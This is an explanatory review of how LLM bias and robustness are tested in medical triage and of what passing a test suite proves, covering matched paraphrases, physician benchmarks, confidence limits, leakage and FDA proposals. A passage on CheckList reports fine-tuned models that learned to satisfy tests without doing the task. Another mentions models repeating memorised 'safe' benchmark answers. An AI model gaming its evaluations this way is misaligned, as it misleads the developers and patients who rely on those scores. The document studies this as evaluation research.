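Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked whether details that should not affect treatment change models' advice more than clinicians'. To test changes in gender and tone, they used 100 patient descriptions. GPT-4 wrote half of them, each a summary of a cancer patient with a question from the patient. The other half were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their health. The researchers left out conditions tied to one sex, because gender can be a real risk factor for these.

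Llama 3 8B then rewrote each description in four ways:

- It swapped the patient's gender.
- It removed all signs of gender.
- It made the patient sound uncertain, with words such as "maybe" and "sort of".
- It made the language more colourful, with words such as "wow" and "really".

The study gave every version to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each model answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage the problem at home (MANAGE), whether the patient should come to a clinic or emergency department (VISIT), and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or some other medical resource (RESOURCE). Each answered three times at temperature 0.7. The "clinicians" were 36 medical students. Three of them read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

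Gourabathina and her co-authors measured stability with mutual information, which expresses how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of cases with answer a before the edit and answer b after it, p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of those answers, and the sum runs over all four combinations of yes and no. The students had significantly higher mutual information than the models for nearly every edit and question. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. On 100 other cases, which the researchers had turned into conversations or summaries, the students changed their advice more than the models did.

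Mutual information is a risky measure for this comparison because it also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model recommends a test for 99 of 100 patients, and none of its answers change after the edit. Its mutual information is 0.08 bits. Suppose the students recommend a test for half the patients and then change 10% of their answers, equally in both directions. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits, so they look far more stable than the model, although only the students changed any answers. The models in the study recommended self-management for hardly anyone and extra resources for almost everyone, so one-sided answers could explain part of the reported gap.

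### The case for a matched paraphrase

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, May 2026) raised a more general objection. A tester cannot change a patient's gender in a text without changing words, and models are sensitive to wording changes that have nothing to do with gender. A different output after such an edit may therefore be a reaction to the new wording rather than to the patient's gender.

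They connect this to a known problem in causal inference. Researchers who measure the effect of a treatment usually assume that every way of giving it has the same effect. A tester can change the described person's gender from female to male by replacing "28F" with "28M", changing the pronouns, or adding "male" to the first sentence. If the model responds differently to each of these, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

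Yang and colleagues do not try to remove the wording effect. They estimate its size with a paraphrase and ask whether the gender edit does more:

1. Calculate what share of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) the edit changes.
2. Have a language model, in this case GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original so that the meaning stays the same and the same share of tokens changes, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, keep the closest paraphrase that changes less than the edit does.
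3. Run the model under test on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase.
4. Test whether the edit moved the output further than the paraphrase did.

One MedPerturb post comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

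Matching the length of the edits matters because longer edits change the model's answer more often. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, Llama 3.1 8B changed its MANAGE answer in 6% of cases and its VISIT answer in 5%. When they changed 60%, the rates were 14% and 13%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite could therefore hide a real effect. If a colourful rewrite is compared with a one-word paraphrase, the test could find an effect that comes only from the amount of new text.

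### 14.9% against 14.1%

Yang and colleagues first tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, after removing questions in which the patient's gender matters. They tested two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table gives the flip rates.

| Model | After a gender swap (%) | After a matched paraphrase (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9 | 14.1 | 0.272 |
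| 70 billion parameters | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.038 |

Swapping the patient's gender changes the smaller model's diagnosis in about one case in seven. Paraphrasing changes it almost as often, which a tester who measured only the gender swap would not know. The difference is about seven questions out of 919. If gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrasing, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 27% of the time (p ≈ 0.27).

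The larger model reacted more to gender than to paraphrases, with about 13 extra flips (p = 0.038). This difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold but would not be after correction for the four tests in this experiment. The smaller model's result is therefore a warning about method and does not justify assuming that models are unaffected by gender.

Gender may affect more of the smaller model's answers than the 0.8% difference between the two rates suggests. The swap and the paraphrase may flip the answers to different questions, and some of the flips after a swap may be reactions to gender. The comparison shows only that the number of flips is not evidence of such reactions.

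### Flip rate, divergence and direction

The flip rate counts only changes of answer, so it includes a fall in the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48% but not a larger fall from 95% to 85%.

Yang and colleagues therefore also measure how far the probabilities move in each case. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original text, Q its probabilities for the edited text, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

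JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

and the sum runs over the answers k. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The fall from 52% to 48% gives a divergence of about 0.001, and the fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.021. For each case, the tester subtracts the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the edit, and then checks whether the average difference is reliably above zero.

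In simulations with effects of known size, these case-by-case measures usually detected moderate effects that the flip rate and mutual information almost always missed. On the question where Llama 3.1 8B said yes for 99 of 100 patients, mutual information detected nothing, however large the simulated effect was. But the case-by-case measures require the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide and which mean little when the answer is long free text.

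Divergence has no direction. Suppose a model becomes slightly less willing to treat every patient whom the tester turns into a woman, while paraphrases push its answers up as often as down. The two kinds of edit could produce the same average divergence, but only the first would harm women as a group. A signed regression can separate them:

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the change in the model's score for case i, dᵢ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. Because d takes only these two values, β is the average change in score after reversing the sign for the swaps to male. Over many cases, changes in random directions largely cancel out in this average, while a small consistent effect remains.

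### Five significant results out of 120

Yang and colleagues then repeated the gender and tone part of MedPerturb with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They tested every combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models, for a total of 120 tests. Because that many tests would produce some significant results by chance, they required a p-value below about 0.004.

Only five tests showed a significant effect, all for colourful language and the smaller model. For example, the colourful rewrites changed that model's answer to the MANAGE question 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrases did. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on any question for either model.

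They also ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7 to compare the effect of the edits with ordinary variation between runs. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the original text, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant difference from the paraphrase. Comparing the edits only with repeated runs would therefore have produced many more apparent reactions to gender and tone. The two comparisons use different statistics, though, so the paraphrase may not account for the whole reduction.

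#### What the missing effects can prove

One hundred cases is a small sample for such a strict threshold. By a rough calculation, if paraphrases flip 5 answers out of 100, an edit must flip about 18 for the difference in flip rates to be significant. The case-by-case measures are more sensitive, but Yang and colleagues warn against reading these results as proof that gender has no effect. They also did not retest GPT-4 or Palmyra-Med, and the 120 tests do not include a signed regression.

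The paraphrases are a second weak point. "Fairly intense" arguably describes a worse pain than "somewhat intense", so a model that sends the patient to a clinic only after the second wording may be responding sensibly. Every such paraphrase adds real changes of meaning to the baseline, which makes the effect of a gender edit harder to detect. The same problem causes false alarms in invariance tests, but here it can hide a fault.

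Length matching also worked poorly for the tone edits, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, about 78% of the paraphrases fell short of the target. A baseline that changes too little makes an edit's effect look larger than it is, so the shortfall may have helped the colourful tone reach significance, but it cannot explain why the uncertain tone had no significant effect.

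### Controls and a real gender effect

To check that their method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues ran a positive control in which they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they took the same patient descriptions, made the patient one year older, and asked the same question. The 70B model showed no significant effect, and for the 8B model only one of the five measures narrowly reached significance at the ordinary 0.05 threshold.

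The positive control is easy to pass because its question is directly about the thing that changed. Passing it shows that the method can detect some changes, but is little evidence that it can detect a shift of a few percentage points.

A test on professional biographies gives better evidence. Earlier research had shown that texts associate men with higher-status occupations. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each, and asked two Qwen3 models whether the person was a professor or a nurse. They measured the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse".

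For both models, β was about −0.5, so changing a man to a woman in the text cut the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%. The effect was highly significant compared with both the matched paraphrase and a fixed irrelevant sentence.

Hardly any answers changed, however. Gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than paraphrases did, or about 31 biographies. The models' log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed an answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer detected the effect for the smaller model, although the regression and the case-by-case divergence still detected it.

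This example also helps interpret the MedPerturb result. An excess of 0.7 percentage points among 100 patients would be less than one changed answer, so the flip rate could not reveal a consistent gender bias of that size in triage.

#### Two earlier studies of race

Yang and colleagues also returned to earlier tests of racial bias. On Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain medication, they found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups for the older model GPT-2 Large. In four of those five, however, a paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of refusing treatment. Two Qwen3 models showed no significant effect of race in a signed regression.

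Their results on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions such as whether to approve an application, are harder to interpret. Describing the applicant as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of "yes" in Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age showed an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing, but the researchers used only measures that ignore the direction of a change. A model that consistently favoured one group could pass such a test if paraphrases caused equally large changes in random directions. An average shift this large towards one group is a reason to compare the directions too before dismissing the effect.

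### The physician benchmark

In September 2026, the MedPerturb group published a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity*. It uses the same four edits and three questions, and draws cases from the two earlier sources as well as from medical exam questions, skin conditions and a set of short clinical scenarios. The study has 6,232 scenarios, each a version of one of 1,954 cases. The tone edits apply only to the two sources that contain patients' own words. GPT-4o wrote the edits under stricter instructions than before, which allowed at most one or two intensifying or hedging words per sentence.

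Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience replaced the medical students. They supplied 7,356 annotations covering 2,454 of the scenarios, with three physicians annotating each. The researchers used the majority verdict on the original version of a case as the correct answer for all its versions. Five models answered every scenario three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

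On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with this key in 91.7% of cases, and individual physicians agreed with it in 90.5%. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit, to exclude edits that had changed the medical situation. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four edits.

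| Question | Physicians | MedGemma 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +0.8 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −3.6 | −13.0 | −14.2 |
| MANAGE | +0.5 | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.2 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| VISIT | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −16.3 | −22.5 |
| RESOURCE | +1.4 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −15.6 | −19.5 |

(The study's summary prints −12.5 for DeepSeek on VISIT, but its detailed results and its own overall average both imply −22.5.)

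MedGemma's small losses are less impressive because it agreed with the physicians in only 74.2% of the original cases, the lowest rate of the five models.

Some of the changes in the models' answers were serious. One cancer patient described a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The uncertain version changed this to "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted to see the patient and arrange tests in either case, but four of the five models recommended both a visit and tests only for the original. Another patient described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version, but all five models recommended them only after the rewrite.

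### Whether the benchmark answers the critique

The filter at least partly controls for changes in meaning. If the model's verdict changes and the physicians' does not, the tester has some reason to attribute the change to the model. But according to the study, two texts can get the same yes or no without being medically equivalent. Physicians may read "some difficulty swallowing" as milder than "difficulty swallowing" and still give the same answer about a visit.

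The filter also makes the physicians look steadier than they were. It removed every case in which their majority changed, which almost guaranteed that their measured change in accuracy would be close to zero. Before filtering, their accuracy fell by about 2 points after the gender edits, and some of that drop was inevitable because the answer key came from their own votes on the original cases.

The study removed cases in which the physicians' majority changed after an edit. Depending on the question, these made up 9.6% to 23.0% of cases for gender edits and 9.4% to 26.5% for tone edits. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so a borderline case could change its majority just because different doctors voted on it. To measure this, the researchers would have had to give the unedited text to a second panel, the human equivalent of a repeat run.

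The study has no matched paraphrase for the models, but its main measure, average accuracy, still gives some protection against mistaking instability for a reaction to the change, which the flip rate does not. If a model's answers only varied at random, some right answers would become wrong and some wrong answers right. The answers to the original texts would vary in the same way, so average accuracy should be about equal before and after the change. A loss of 13 points over hundreds of cases must have a more systematic cause.

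That cause need not be gender or tone. The changes in accuracy on VISIT, again on the filtered cases, show why.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | −3.0 | −13.8 | −23.1 |
| Gender removed | −3.4 | −15.9 | −23.7 |
| Colourful tone | −8.1 | −15.7 | −21.4 |
| Uncertain tone | −9.4 | −19.9 | −21.8 |

DeepSeek lost between 21 and 24 points on all four edited versions. Swapping a patient's gender, removing it and adding a few hedging words seem unlikely to lower the score by such similar amounts for separate reasons, so a more natural explanation is something all four versions share. One candidate is that GPT-4o rewrote all of them, while the originals came straight from their sources. Testing DeepSeek on GPT-4o paraphrases that leave gender and tone unchanged would check this directly. If it lost 22 points on those too, the drop would have nothing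 to do with gender.

GPT-4o lost more after tone edits than after gender edits. The difference could be a reaction to tone or a result of the greater amount of new text. The tone edits also come from only two of the sources, so the rows do not cover the same patients.

The physicians and the paraphrase therefore answer different objections, and a convincing test needs both.

| Other explanation for a changed answer | Control |
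|---|---|
| The model varies from run to run | Repeat the original text |
| The model reacts to any new wording | Use a paraphrase matched for length |
| The edit changed the medical situation | Have physicians judge both versions |

The physicians could also judge the paraphrases, which would remove those that make an ache sound worse. This would be expensive, because the study paid its American physicians $200 an hour and each additional version of a case needs three more readings.

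Neither study provides much evidence about the newest models. The physician benchmark tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and the MedPerturb reanalysis used two versions of Llama 3.1. Current models may well be more stable, since the larger model in the MedQA experiment flipped its answer about half as often as the smaller one, after both swaps and paraphrases.

### General instability as a hazard in triage

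If a gender swap changes no more answers than a paraphrase does, the changes don't support a claim of gender bias, but they still show that the model is unstable. The smaller model in the MedQA experiment gave a different diagnosis for about one question in seven after a small rewording of one sentence. Wrong advice is equally dangerous to a patient whether a neutral word or the patient's gender caused it.

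In triage, such errors can harm patients in either direction. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on the Emergency Severity Index, which American emergency departments use to rank patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A rating that is not urgent enough can delay treatment for a sick child, while one that is too urgent takes staff and beds from other patients. The researchers therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

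The team added one line of background to each description of a child, such as the family's insurance or the time of arrival, and told the models to ignore such details. The rating changed in 16.02% of comparisons for the basic version of Qwen2.5 7B, and in 5.27% for a version the team had trained further on triage cases. Nearly all changes were by one level.

Aljohani and colleagues attribute these changes to the added information because they switched off random sampling. That deals with chance but not with sensitivity to wording, since every edited description has an extra line that the original lacks. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi's study has the same problem because it compared questions that opened with a patient's race and sex with questions that did not. The triage study's added lines come in contrasting versions, such as "commercially insured" and "uninsured", so a tester can make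 a fairer comparison between two descriptions that both have an extra line.

The distinction also affects the remedy. A model that reacts specifically to gender needs correction on gender, and a hospital might hide the patient's gender from it when it is medically irrelevant. Hiding gender does not help with a model that reacts to any rewording. Asking such a model several times and taking the majority answer reduces variation between runs but does not remove a consistent reaction to wording. GPT-4o lost accuracy in the physician benchmark even though each of its answers was already the majority of three responses. A hospital could instead submit several paraphrases of the same description and pass the case to a nurse whenever the answers differ.

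A model that is sensitive to wording in general can still treat groups unequally. Gourabathina and colleagues chose uncertain and colourful language partly because earlier research had linked such styles to under-represented patients and to poorer care. If some groups of patients hedge more when describing symptoms, a model that reacts to hedging will give them different advice without using their gender or race. A gender-swap test would not detect this because it keeps the patient's writing style the same.

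## What passing a test suite shows

A developer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the expected answer is right, a single failure proves that the model has a fault, while a pass shows only that the model gave acceptable answers to the cases in the test.

### CheckList's fairness checks

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models on sentences such as "I am a black woman", in which only the group and the noun varied. The three commercial services correctly labelled every sentence neutral. The researchers concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A service could pass and still rate complaints differently depending on the writer's dialect, because the test sentences include no complaints and do not vary in dialect.

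BERT failed the same check. It always chose "negative" when the person was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and "positive" when the person was Asian or straight. BERT had learned only those two labels, which explains why it rarely chose "neutral" but not why its answer depended on the group.

Perspective's results show how narrowly a pass can apply. It correctly classified almost all of HateCheck's examples of harmless profanity, such as swearing about one's day. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tested it on texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. Its accuracy on harmless texts was 81.5% for those by GPT-3.5 and 46.3% for those by GPT-4. About 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 53% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's texts were also less fluent, so profanity may not explain the whole drop. Still, the HateCheck result was a poor guide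 to how Perspective would handle swearing in texts about a protected group.

### How far a clean result limits the failure rate

Suppose a model fails a share p of all cases of some kind, and a tester draws n of them independently. The model passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 300 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting n operations without complications approximate this limit as 3/n when n is above 30.

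Common software can hide the uncertainty that remains when a model passes every test. A bootstrap estimates the margin of error by redrawing from the observed results, so if these are all passes, the interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out this problem and instead gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, 1 − 0.025^(1/n) for n cases, which is 1.2% for 300 cases.

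Even a true error rate of 1% may be too high, because a service that answers 10,000 such questions a day would make about 100 errors a day.

#### Cases from the same template

If the 300 cases come from three templates with 100 cases each, and the model either passes every case from a template or fails every one, the tester has made only three independent observations. With n = 3, the upper limit on the failure rate is 63%.

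Most suites fall between these extremes. A standard way to estimate the equivalent number of independent cases is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ measures how strongly results within a template agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 cases are equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and the limit is about 10%.

HateCheck has many more templates, but its cases overlap too. Wang and Song count 421 templates that the suite fills identically for all seven groups, and these produce 2,947 of the 3,728 cases. If every case were independent, a perfect result would put an upper bound of 0.08% on the failure rate. Counting each of those templates once leaves at most 1,202 independent cases, which raises the bound to at least 0.25%.

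Some recent studies account for the dependence between related test results. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, treats its 47 templates rather than its 201 tasks as the independent units. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempts 15 tasks five times, and ignoring the repetition typically makes the intervals about 1.5 times narrower. The correction can change a conclusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) measured a small model's progress on 889 items from 25 templates. When the analysis grouped the items by template, the gain from the third round of training was indistinguishable from zero in three of four runs.

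#### A different mix of cases

The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful. *Checking HATECHECK* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) used two collections of labelled tweets as ordinary data, and 5.8% of the tweets in one and 5.0% in the other are hateful.

Suppose a system misses 2% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its overall error rate would be 4.5% on HateCheck's mix of hateful and harmless texts, and 9.6% on tweets of which 5% are hateful. A tester who knows the real proportions can correct for this difference by weighting the results, but weighting cannot account for kinds of text that the suite leaves out.

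### Training a model on HateCheck

A developer whose model fails a test may want to train it on similar cases. To study the effects of doing so, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on one of the two tweet collections, then on part of HateCheck, and tested it on material they had held back. In some runs they held back all the cases for one functionality, and in others a whole class of related functionalities, such as the two negation tests, or every case about one identity group. They held back each functionality, class and group once.

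| Test material | Runs per tweet collection | Effect of training on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out functionality | 29 | significant gain |
| Held-out identity group | 7 | significant and larger gain |
| Held-out class of functionalities | 11 | no significant change |
| Ordinary tweets | – | significant loss |

The gain on identity groups is the least surprising, because the held-out cases use the same templates as the training cases with a different group's name. The gain on held-out functionalities also seems to depend on training with similar ones. The model improved on harmless negations such as "No Muslim deserves to die" when it still trained on hateful negations, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers held back both.

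One tweet suggests how the training did damage. Its writer asked for a scholarship and typed a space between every letter. The probability the model gave to the correct label, "not hateful", fell from 98.5% before training on HateCheck to 1.4% afterwards. All of HateCheck's tests with unusual spelling or spacing contain hate speech, so the model had probably learned to treat odd spacing as a sign of hate.

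### The same experiment on CheckList's tasks

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) extended the work to CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They first trained versions of BERT on ordinary data for each task, then continued training on either the suite alone or a mixture of suite and ordinary data. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test data. For reading comprehension, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly.

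| Training | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Then the suite alone | 82.3 | 89.4 | 3.8 |
| Then the mixture | 90.8 | 91.8 | 83.4 |

When trained on the suite alone, the reading model lost almost all of its general ability, although it still passed roughly nine in ten cases of the kinds it had trained on. Mixing ordinary data into the training prevented most of this loss.

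To measure both abilities together, the researchers combined the ordinary score a and the average pass rate b into

G = 2ab / (a + b)

which is low if either is low. The next table gives G, in per cent, for the models trained on the mixture.

| Tests used | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before any suite training | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Functionalities seen in training | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
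| Held-out functionalities | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Held-out classes | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

A developer who tested the reading model only on functionalities from training would measure a gain of 22 points. The gain was less than one point on held-out functionalities, and the score fell on held-out classes. Much more of the improvement carried over for sentiment, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

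Some models learned to pass the tests without doing the task. After a second stage of training that used only invariance and directional tests, one sentiment model labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were. It labelled almost none of the minimum functionality cases negative. Some reading comprehension models answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, which is enough to satisfy an invariance test.

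The original sentiment model passed other tests without special training. Its average confidence on the suite was already 97%, so it could hardly fail a directional test that required its confidence not to rise.

Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods. They studied only BERT, and a much larger model might lose less of its ordinary ability. A team that trains on its tests anyway needs to evaluate the model on ordinary data and on whole classes of unseen tests to find out whether it has improved.

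### Public tests in training data

Developers can also unintentionally train a model on a suite, because training text from the web may include public tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, adds that test questions users enter into chatbots can end up in later training data. It also describes training sets that repeat a benchmark's maths problems with different numbers. Template suites are especially vulnerable to such near-copies, because a few leaked cases reveal the pattern of all the others.

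Test questions that leak into training data can raise scores considerably. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, reports that including complete benchmark test sets late in training substantially affected performance. It also reports that another open model, OLMo 2 1B, scored 4.3 points higher on questions whose exact text appeared in its training data. Some of these matches were false positives, and questions that appear often on the web may be easier anyway.

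OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.999 out of 1 on HateCheck, and Shen and colleagues suspect that its training data overlapped with the test cases. Its F1 score was 0.852 on their new machine-written texts and 0.632 on posts by people. The gap alone suggests leakage but does not prove it, because scores also vary between sets of new text. For example, the service scored 0.905 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.658 on texts by GPT-4.

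Researchers disagree about how much leakage affects tests of social bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) considers public bias benchmarks particularly exposed to leakage and warns that models may repeat memorised "safe" answers. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) checked four such datasets for signs of memorisation in the probabilities a model gives to words. It found no suspicious items but acknowledges that no such check can rule out leakage.

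Rewriting the tests is another way to check for memorisation. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved inconsistently when researchers replaced a benchmark's request for offensive slurs with a variant. The study cautions that this does not show that the model had memorised the original. General sensitivity to wording could produce the same result, and a matched paraphrase does not separate the two explanations, because it also differs from the memorised text. Outsiders can't settle the question for closed models by searching the training data.

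Memorised labels may also help explain the high HateCheck scores of the four current models that Wang and Song tested. They cannot be the whole explanation, however, because one of the models changed its answers about immigrants when the prompt included a definition.

### Harm, tolerable rates and private cases

A plain failure rate counts every error equally. In emergency triage, underestimating a patient's urgency is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose two models make these errors per 1,000 patients, and a hospital considers an underestimate 20 times as harmful as an overestimate.

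| | Rated too low | Rated too high | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 220 |
| Model B | 2 | 60 | 62 | 100 |

Model B makes twice as many errors but does less than half the harm. The weight of 20 is a judgement, but the hospital does not need an exact value, because B is preferable at any weight above 5.

Some failures should block a release even if the average score is high. On the severity scale that CheckList's testers used, level 3 is a bug worth fixing, level 4 may make a model unfit for production, and level 5 means the model should not be in production. A test suite also needs enough cases for each serious failure. If only 10 of 300 cases concern a particular emergency, passing all 10 limits the failure rate for that emergency to 26%, whereas passing all 300 limits the overall failure rate to 1%.

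The tester should set the tolerable failure rate before running the tests, because that rate determines how many cases are needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, or about 4,700 if the plan allows one failure.

Setting the number of attempts in advance also matters. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent cases. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is about 63%. Fixing a model's failures and rerunning the same suite causes a similar problem, because the model has been adapted to the test.

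Keeping test cases private protects against both leakage and repeated repair. The tester should hold back whole templates and whole classes of behaviour, not just a random selection from each template, because BERT did well on new cases of familiar kinds without a matching gain on unfamiliar ones. A commercial service may later train on private cases sent to it, so the tester also needs an agreement that prevents this or a supply of new cases.

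### What the FDA has asked for

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that considers how to evaluate these devices. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the paper's central proposal as a "competency-based approach", similar to how doctors are evaluated. According to the FDA (2026), the assessment could include benchmarking outside clinical use.

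The paper also proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, which is similar to weighting failures by harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this proposal.

None of this is a requirement. The FDA states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from companies. The paper lists 26 questions, and Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper leaves sample sizes open. A company therefore cannot cite it as requiring invariance tests, setting a pass mark or accepting 300 clean cases as sufficient.

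The FDA has been cautious about fixed tests before. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to Medical Device Network, the agency's view is that static benchmarks help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions. Formal guidance may follow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.
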